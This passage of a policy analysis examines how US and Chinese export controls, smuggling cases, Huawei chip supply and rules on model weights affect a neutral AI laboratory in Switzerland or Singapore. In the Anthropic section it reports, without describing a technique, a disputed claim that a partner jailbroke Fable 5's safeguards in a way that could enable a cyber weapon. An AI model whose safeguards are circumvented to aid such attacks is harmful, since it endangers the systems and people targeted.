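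On 24 June 2025 officials from BIS visited Megaspeed for a post-shipment verification, a check on whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The visit was voluntary, and Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, Alice Huang, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. The ministry says Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through this visit. The two governments' investigations of the company had by then overlapped for about four months.

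The police wanted to compare the companies' declarations with records in the countries the servers came from and went to. In particular, they sought information from Super Micro. The ministry says the company provided limited cooperation, but Super Micro has claimed that it did cooperate, according to *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026). Singapore asked American officials for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. In November 2026 it said it had still received little help.

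The American authorities may have had a legal reason to withhold information, since they were also building a criminal case against people linked to Super Micro. Without it, Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing information about her role that she knew to be inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

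Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated the complaint in Canberra on 24 November 2026, telling reporters, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He said Singapore and the United States were working on a mechanism that would let Washington enforce its own controls, but that Singapore lacked full information on where the chips ended up.

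### The resignation at Nvidia and the American response

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick postponed adding Singapore to the countries that need a licence several times, according to a Semafor report summarised in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026). The department announced the requirement on 16 November 2026.

A week later it moved to add seven companies to the Entity List. Three were in Singapore (Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions), three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. On the same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang after President Trump called for his return.

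Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing therefore does not establish that anyone diverted chips. Apex belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Reuters. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights.

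This standard of proof is much lower than a criminal court's. Singapore found insufficient evidence to charge Alice Huang, and the American investigation had produced no reported charges against Megaspeed by the time of the listing. BIS could still cut the company off from new American hardware within weeks. A laboratory under similar suspicion might lose its supply long before it could clear its name.

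### The Super Micro indictment

American prosecutors unsealed their own server case on 19 March 2026, an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro. They are a co-founder who was a senior executive and board member, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Each faces three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the US government, CFO Dive reports.

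The U.S. Department of Justice quotes Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, as saying that the defendants took part in "a systematic scheme" to divert servers to customers in China. *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that they allegedly sold the machines to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and coordinated their shipment to Chinese buyers. *Supermicro Co-Founder Exported AI Tech To China, Feds Say* (Berg, 2026) values the servers at $2.5 billion. Super Micro itself is not a defendant, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

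In this indictment, American prosecutors, unlike those in Singapore, charge breaches of export law, allege that the servers went to China, and accuse people inside a server maker's supply chain. The Singapore prosecutors treat Super Micro as a victim of its customers' false statements. Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different sales and different employees. The indictment weakens the idea that diversion is mainly a problem of lax trading hubs, because the alleged scheme began with a supplier based in California.

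### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

Prosecutions are a poor measure of total diversion. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments counted six investigations under the Trump administration that had led to charges against 17 defendants over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. That count omits any diversion that investigators missed, and some defendants may be acquitted.

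In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in total in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It extrapolated from reported cases and other indirect evidence because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The top of the range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough estimate.

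The Financial Times took a narrower approach in July 2025. It examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. The figure rests on documents rather than extrapolation, but sellers in an illegal market may exaggerate what they can deliver.

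The table puts these figures on one scale. It assumes that a server with eight chips costs $300,000. Newer servers cost more, so the conversions from dollars may be too high.

| Case or estimate | Reported size | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case, as of March 2025 | $390 million | 10,000 |
| Singapore charges of November 2026 | 917 servers | 7,300 |
| Super Micro indictment | $2.5 billion | 67,000 |
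| Financial Times, three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | At least 27,000 |
| CNAS, all of 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 (median) |

The two Singapore figures may describe many of the same servers, so adding them could count those servers twice. If every server in the Singapore case had reached China, the case would account for perhaps 7% of the CNAS median for a single year, although the alleged offences took place over more than one year. Singapore's courts are therefore dealing with a small part of the suspected trade. The alleged sales in the Super Micro indictment are several times larger, but reports of that case do not identify the Southeast Asian country involved.

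### A trading hub as a host

A joint AI laboratory in Singapore could not avoid the BIS licence requirement through good conduct alone, because the requirement applies to the country. The laboratory would pose much less risk of diversion than a trader who buys servers and ships them across a border. It would keep its machines in one building, where an inspector could count them, and would have no business reason to resell them. Yet it would still have to deal with the consequences of what traders allegedly did, as universities that have never exported a chip already do.

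The qualities that make Singapore attractive as a host also make diversion harder to detect there. Companies can set up quickly, buy goods that never enter the country, and move others through the port within days. The government could slow diversion by inspecting far more shipments, but this would also slow legitimate trade, which is central to the economy, and the government would still depend on other countries for evidence of where the goods went.

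Singapore's enforcement record is better than some of its critics in Washington have suggested. Its police raided the traders within weeks of opening their investigation, and prosecutors have kept adding defendants for almost two years. The government also let BIS officials check Megaspeed's premises. A similar check in Switzerland would need special permission under Article 271 of the Criminal Code. If Washington made regular inspections a condition for supplying a laboratory, Singapore could probably agree more easily than Switzerland.

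China might see the same openness as a reason for caution. Singapore describes its planned mechanism as a way for America to enforce American law, in keeping with the principle that Singapore does not enforce it itself. A Chinese scientist at the laboratory may care little which government formally carries out an inspection. China could reasonably ask for a treaty that limits what inspectors may examine and protects visiting staff, while America would want inspectors to see enough to confirm that the chips are still there. Inspectors could count chips and check their serial numbers without access to either side's models.

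Inspections would do less to resolve concerns about remote access, because Chinese developers can use a chip without removing it from its rack. Megaspeed's alleged diversion of chips and its lawful rental business became part of the same political argument, and the US government responded to both.

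## Chinese chips and Chinese export controls, 2025 to 2026

If the United States refused to supply a neutral host with AI chips, the obvious alternative would be China. Huawei, a telecommunications company, designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Chinese government supports its efforts to sell them abroad. But a host that bought them could face American penalties just for using them, and China has few available to export.

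### The American guidance on Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and published guidance on Chinese AI chips. BIS originally stated in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days it replaced this with a warning about the "risks" of using Chinese chips. The new wording allows that a particular chip may have been made lawfully, but the legal argument behind it is still far-reaching.

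BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a rule that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know of a violation connected with it. BIS argues that Chinese chips above the control threshold are probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, because Chinese designers and factories rely on American technology. If so, the designer probably needed a US licence to send its design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the chips. If nobody obtained these licences, making the chips broke US law, and anyone who uses the chips knowing this also breaks it.

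The EAR count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and BIS used the same phrase in the guidance. An operator that has read the guidance would therefore struggle to claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS put companies in the United States and abroad on notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, reads the guidance as creating a presumption of a violation.

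The argument is strongest for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. A teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI found TSMC-made processors inside it, and TSMC would have needed a US licence to make them for Huawei. The newer Ascend 950 probably comes from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, so the argument depends more on the equipment in SMIC's factories. BIS named only the 910B, 910C and 910D, but called the list illustrative. The 950's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold, so the same presumption would apply.

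BIS lists prison, fines and loss of export privileges as possible penalties. A Swiss operator's staff would have little reason to fear prison if they stayed in Switzerland, since Swiss law generally rules out extradition for breaches of another country's trade rules. Losing export privileges would be much worse, because it could cut the operator off from American chips and software. A university that ran a small Huawei cluster for the joint laboratory might put its much larger Nvidia cluster at risk. An operator in Singapore would face the same threat. The rule also covers financing and servicing, so banks and maintenance contractors with American business would have reason to stay away.

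BIS promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. A laboratory could therefore take an Ascend chip apart, but the exemption would not cover a cluster that runs models.

On 21 May 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce responded by warning that anyone who carried out the American guidance, or helped to do so, might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with staff or sales in China could therefore get into legal trouble there if it cancelled a Huawei order and cited the guidance as its reason.

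### Malaysia's Huawei project

On 19 May 2025, within a week of the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to use Ascend-powered AI servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly cited the project as evidence that Chinese AI technology was spreading. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation. The trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed, and Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

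Malaysia backed away from Huawei without Washington punishing anyone. The timing suggests that Malaysia wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, although the government never confirmed this. It had good reason to be careful because the country's data centre industry relied heavily on Nvidia's chips.

But in September 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that state-linked Telekom Malaysia runs the project, which aims to keep sensitive government data in the country. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei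 Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) notes that Malaysia had not announced a supplier as of 8 September and that the number of chips was unclear.

A joint laboratory needs American users, unlike a national cloud for government data. An American scientist who ran a test on an Ascend cluster in Geneva would be using the chips, and an American developer would be unlikely to send its model there. Even if the Swiss operator accepted the risk, the laboratory would probably serve only the Chinese side.

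### Chinese chips by number and performance

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips have the combined rated performance of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for some of the same scarce memory.

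The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as the H100. The older 910C's rated performance is higher, at about 80% of an H100's. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well as an H100 in practice, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

The table applies these ratios to the three sizes of testing centre considered earlier under the diffusion rule, using the 950's rated performance and DeepSeek's result for the 910C.

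| H100-equivalents | Ascend 950s needed | Or Ascend 910Cs needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 computing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9,900 | 8,300 | 0.6% |
| 60,000 | 119,000 | 100,000 | 7% |
| 400,000 | 790,000 | 667,000 | 45% |

China could spare enough chips for the smallest centre if Beijing wanted it to succeed, but they would cost much more than American ones. 9,900 Ascend 950s would cost about $200 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, while Nvidia B300s with the same total rated performance would cost about $60 million.

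The middle-sized centre would compete with Chinese developers for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 chips of the 950DT version, which has faster memory, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei cannot meet demand and recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%.

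The largest centre would take almost half of Huawei's output for the year. Even all of it would amount to less than the estimated one million H100s in the largest cluster.

Supply may not improve quickly, because high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled millions of foreign memory units before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Using smuggled memory or slower types would raise that share somewhat.

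Software is another obstacle, especially for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers still train their leading models mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them.

Running an existing model is much easier. A server with eight 910Cs has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek's R1, which needs two H100 servers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that the 910C does not directly support the 8-bit number format DeepSeek uses for training, but that DeepSeek has got around this by converting its models to another 8-bit format. A small laboratory could therefore use Huawei's machines to examine Chinese models, if it accepted the legal risk.

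Huawei has little experience of supplying such a customer. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia but sold none. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei bid in 2026 to supply 2,008 chips to the Egyptian government. A sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. If all of them were 950s, they would match about 1,000 H100s.

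The US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A neutral state might therefore gain more from considering a Huawei cluster than from buying one. A credible Chinese offer could give Switzerland some of the bargaining power that its machine industry gave it in 1951, although the US might impose new restrictions instead of making a better offer.

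### Rare earths and other materials

China's best-known economic weapon is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

In October 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce copied American export law by extending its controls to goods made abroad. Its Notice 61 required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made magnets and materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare earth technology. The American *de minimis* threshold is often 25%. The ministry said it would decide case by case on applications connected with advanced chips or with AI research that had potential military uses.

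China suspended these rules after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, before the part on foreign-made goods took effect. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension for only two months, until 10 January 2027. The suspension covers six notices, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) identifies as numbers 55 to 58, 61 and 62. It does not cover the licence requirement that China introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.

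China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

These controls would be a clumsy way to stop a laboratory in Zurich. The laboratory would buy finished servers rather than rare earths, so China would have to pressure the companies that make chips, chipmaking machines and other components. Those companies could draw on their stockpiles, and the laboratory could keep running the servers it already had. A shortage would also hurt all the companies' other customers, including Chinese ones.

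China's export controls work better against Washington. As part of the same truce, the United States suspended for one year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. If Beijing wanted a joint laboratory to have American chips, it could ask for a licence as part of a trade deal. It could also make future mineral supplies conditional on Washington not interfering with the laboratory.

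### The Manus case

China's controls on technology would more directly affect a Chinese developer that wanted to send an unpublished model abroad. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, points out that one entry covers speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. It does not cover AI models in general. However, the Export Control Law of 2020 lets the authorities require a licence for an unlisted technology if its export might endanger national security. Like the EAR, the law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

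Beijing used a different law in its most important AI case so far, which concerned Manus, an AI agent. An agent is a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company founded in 2022, developed an early version of Manus. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook, in a deal that press reports valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

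In January 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports and data transfers. Manus executives reportedly faced restrictions on leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that it was prohibiting the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the announcement was a single sentence and did not name Meta.

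The decision came from China's security review of foreign investment. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed use of this review to undo a cross-border AI deal. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chinese law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the commission described the target as the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. Chambers infers that the early research in China gave the authorities their legal basis. The law does not allow appeals against such decisions.

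Meta complied with the Chinese order. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told users it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the acquisition. A Chinese order does not bind an American company in the United States, but Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly advertisers. That income and the position of Manus's founders probably gave Beijing much of its influence.

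Lawyers differ on how much the case reveals about technology exports. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks the transfer of AI technology developed in China was one of the main concerns, and concludes that moving a company to Singapore will not protect it if the business is still Chinese in substance. Chambers is more cautious because the authorities never found that Manus had broken the technology export rules. Both can be right, because a government worried about losing technology may choose investment law as the easier way to prevent the loss.

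### Sending a Chinese model to Zurich

The investment review that Beijing used against Manus would probably not apply if a Chinese developer lent an unpublished model to a laboratory in Zurich, because the developer would not be selling itself to a foreign buyer. It might apply if the laboratory gained control of the developer or its technology. Otherwise, Beijing would be more likely to use its technology export and data rules, or simply tell the developer not to go ahead.

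Beijing could pressure a developer like DeepSeek far more easily than it could pressure Manus, because DeepSeek has its offices, engineers and data centres in China, while Manus had already moved its headquarters and most of its staff out. Setting up a Swiss or Singaporean subsidiary to hold the model would not help much if Beijing looked at who had developed it and where.

Beijing would also have reason to be strict before the model left China. It could order Meta to give back a company, but it could not be sure that a laboratory had deleted every copy of a model's weights. A developer would therefore need clear permission in advance, preferably covering who may use the model, whether Americans may examine its weights, and what happens to the copies if relations worsen. A promise from the Swiss government could reassure Beijing but not replace Chinese consent. These concerns do not apply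 to models with published weights.

### Two vetoes of unequal strength

The United States and China are about equally able to prevent a laboratory from being a joint one. Either government can keep its own companies' unpublished models and its scientists away, and no neutral host can force them to take part.

The United States has more leverage over hardware than China does. It can make it very difficult for a host to build a large cluster, because the Chinese alternative is small, expensive and legally risky. China has no comparable way to stop a Swiss laboratory from buying Nvidia servers. The laboratory could keep its cluster if China withdrew, and go on testing American models and published Chinese ones. If the United States withdrew, a laboratory with Huawei's chips could test Chinese models on a modest scale but would have trouble expanding.

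China could narrow this gap by using its rare earths to bargain for the laboratory's chips. But a laboratory would need assurances that lasted for years, and the supply would still depend on relations between the two governments, which in November 2026 extended parts of their truce by only two months.

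## Who controls model weights held abroad, 2025 to 2026

A neutral host with enough chips would still need models to run on them. A few American companies hold the weights of the leading closed models (those with private weights).

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. Each chip has to be made in a factory, but a model's weights are a large file, and a copy works as well as the original. Copying DeepSeek's R1 over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered the risk of diversion even greater for weights than for chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere immediately.

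Model weights are also harder to buy than chips. A Swiss university can order Nvidia's chips from several server makers, but only the developer can supply the weights of a closed model. It may refuse because it fears theft or doesn't want to help competitors. A host therefore has to persuade the developer before the question of a US licence comes up.

### The weights control of January 2025

The diffusion rule added model weights to the US control list under a new entry, 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2025) explains. BIS excluded models with published weights, and also closed models less capable than the best published one.

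The second exclusion meant that the threshold could rise above 10²⁶ operations as open models improved. For example, if training a model as capable as the best open one had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer than that would have been exempt from the control.

BIS required a licence to send covered weights to any country. The main exception depended on where the recipient was headquartered, according to AGORA's copy of the regulations, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner countries could receive weights without a licence and keep them anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if they stored them securely. BIS would presume denial of licences to send weights to anyone else. The middle tier of countries had a quota for chips but none for weights.

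The storage conditions included the federal security standard and staff vetting that BIS required of validated end users. The weights also had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the model. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow interface, such as one that accepted questions and returned answers.

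For a model the size of R1, the six-month limit is about 43 kilobytes per second. About 200 copies of the model would reach it if each wrote 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Researchers who record a model's internal activity would exceed it much sooner, since R1 produces hundreds of kilobytes of this data for every token. The condition made sense as protection against theft, but it would have hampered the research for which a laboratory most needs the weights.

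BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights. If a centre near Zurich had used controlled chips to train its own closed model above the threshold, the model's weights would have been subject to the EAR. The centre would have needed a US licence to send them to a partner institute in Singapore, even if no American had worked on the model.

### What a Swiss or Singaporean institute would have needed

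An institute in Zurich or Singapore would have needed the developer's agreement to hold a covered American model. The developer would then have had to apply for a licence and overcome the presumption of denial. Even approval as a national validated end user would not have let a Swiss operator store such a model's weights on its own site without further permission.

The institute could have asked an American or Dutch company to own or run the machines in Zurich. If the company met the security conditions, it could have stored the weights there without a licence and let the institute use the model through an interface. But the company would have controlled the copy, and the institute would have gained little over using the developer's servers in the United States. An institute with its headquarters in Dublin could have received the weights itself.

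Showing the weights to Chinese staff could also have counted as an export to China. BIS's exemption covered permanent employees of companies from the United States and the 18 partners, but not visiting scientists or the staff of a Swiss institute. A joint laboratory would probably have needed separate licences before its Chinese members could examine American weights.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

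On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. One, Mythos 5, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The other, Fable 5, is essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier.

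Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. HSF Kramer report that the department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a public rule or comment period. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

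Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Foreign persons include organisations incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees and would have covered a laboratory in Geneva.

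Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also let BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not identify such a user among Anthropic's customers, and he applied the licence requirement to every country, including US allies.

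The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

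Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to give its own foreign staff access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that organisations not on the list remained barred. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

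A foreign testing body could do little to protect itself from such an order. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the letter as worded made no exception for it. A Swiss institute with a similar testing agreement would have lost access too.

### Whether using a model is an export

The BIS advice that had left rented chips outside the EAR also applied to software used over a network. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick's letter went much further than the earlier advice.

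Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating a user's exchange with Fable as a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch, because the user receives an answer but does not see the model's weights, design or source code. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the essay points out that BIS does not count a merely potential disclosure as a release. It also notes that the EAR excludes compiled programs from the rule on disclosures to foreigners in the United States, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from them.

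*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify. This argument works better for particular dangerous answers than for a ban on every foreign use of a model, including translation and homework. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from ordinary uses.

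Both agree that the law is clearer for weights than for remote queries. Someone who receives the weights has received the technology itself, so the US government would have a much stronger case for stopping a transfer to Zurich than it had for blocking queries sent from there.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later. Commerce's legal argument may have been weak, but Fable 5 was still unavailable for 19 days.

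### Control without a weights rule

When Lutnick sent the letter, 4E091 was still on the control list, although BIS was not enforcing it. It would have been of little use to him because Fable's users never received its weights, and the diffusion rule deliberately did not restrict the use of models over the internet. The letter restricted two models more severely than the government had proposed to restrict any model through the rule.

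Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but obeyed within hours. An American developer is unlikely to keep a Swiss laboratory connected while it contests an order, because its staff, servers and main offices are within reach of US courts and regulators.

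The US government did not always need an order to limit access. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the Trump administration and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

A presidential order of 2 June called for voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on the most advanced models. By August the administration had reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models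 with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to a neutral host, because a developer might turn down a request from Bern or Singapore over terms that neither government can read.

### Legal powers after the repeal of 4E091

BIS removed 4E091 from the control list in November 2026. This ended the special licence requirement for advanced weights and the presumption of denial for Swiss and Singaporean institutes. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to models in that entry, so that rule no longer makes a model trained by a Zurich laboratory subject to the EAR.

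An American developer can therefore usually send its weights to a Swiss institute without a licence, provided the transfer does not serve a prohibited user or use. This would be hard to check if Chinese scientists could examine the weights in Zurich, especially if any worked for a military or intelligence body.

The government could also stop the transfer with another is-informed letter. If it wanted a control that applied to all developers, it could use 0Y521, a holding category for technologies that do not yet have their own entry on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category to publish technical criteria for models of concern. Sanctions law is another possibility, but the Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis for restricting access to a model, partly because Congress has barred the use of sanctions powers against "informational materials".

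A cautious developer would therefore probably ask Washington before sending weights abroad, even where no rule required it. The repeal removed a formal obstacle for neutral states but gave them no right to receive anything.

### Three ways to examine a model

A laboratory can hold a closed model's weights, test the model on the developer's servers, or work with an open model. The June withdrawal makes the risks of remote testing fairly clear.

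| Way of examining a model | Who can end access | How fast | Models available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding closed weights | The host, or Swiss or Singaporean authorities; others can stop only new deliveries | An existing copy keeps working until the host deletes it or loses its machines | The leading models, if the developer agrees |
| Remote access | The developer or its government | Hours | The leading models that the developer offers |
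| Open weights | Nobody, once the host has a copy | Does not apply to existing copies | About one generation behind |

Holding the weights gives the laboratory the most freedom. It can retrain the model, study its internal activity and repeat a test years later on the same version. Washington could forbid the laboratory to pass the weights on and could threaten its supply of chips, but it could not remotely delete a copy stored in Zurich. This would change if the developer kept a key to the machines or if several parties shared custody. A model also goes out of date, and the developer could refuse to send its successor.

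A copy of the weights in Zurich does not give the host this independence if an American company runs the server, because the company can shut the laboratory out as easily as if the server were in California. BIS recognised in 2025 that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers.

Remote access is much easier to arrange. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier testing agreements that gave a US standards agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. A neutral laboratory could seek similar terms and would need few chips of its own, but the developer would decide which version the laboratory could test and how deeply. Because the June order did not cover other developers' models, the laboratory could reduce the damage from a sudden cut-off by testing models from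 several companies, though this would not help if the US government acted against all of them at once.

The laboratory needs no continuing permission to use open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Governments can still restrict future releases or the chips the models run on. Lawfare reports that the day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised its "borderless access".

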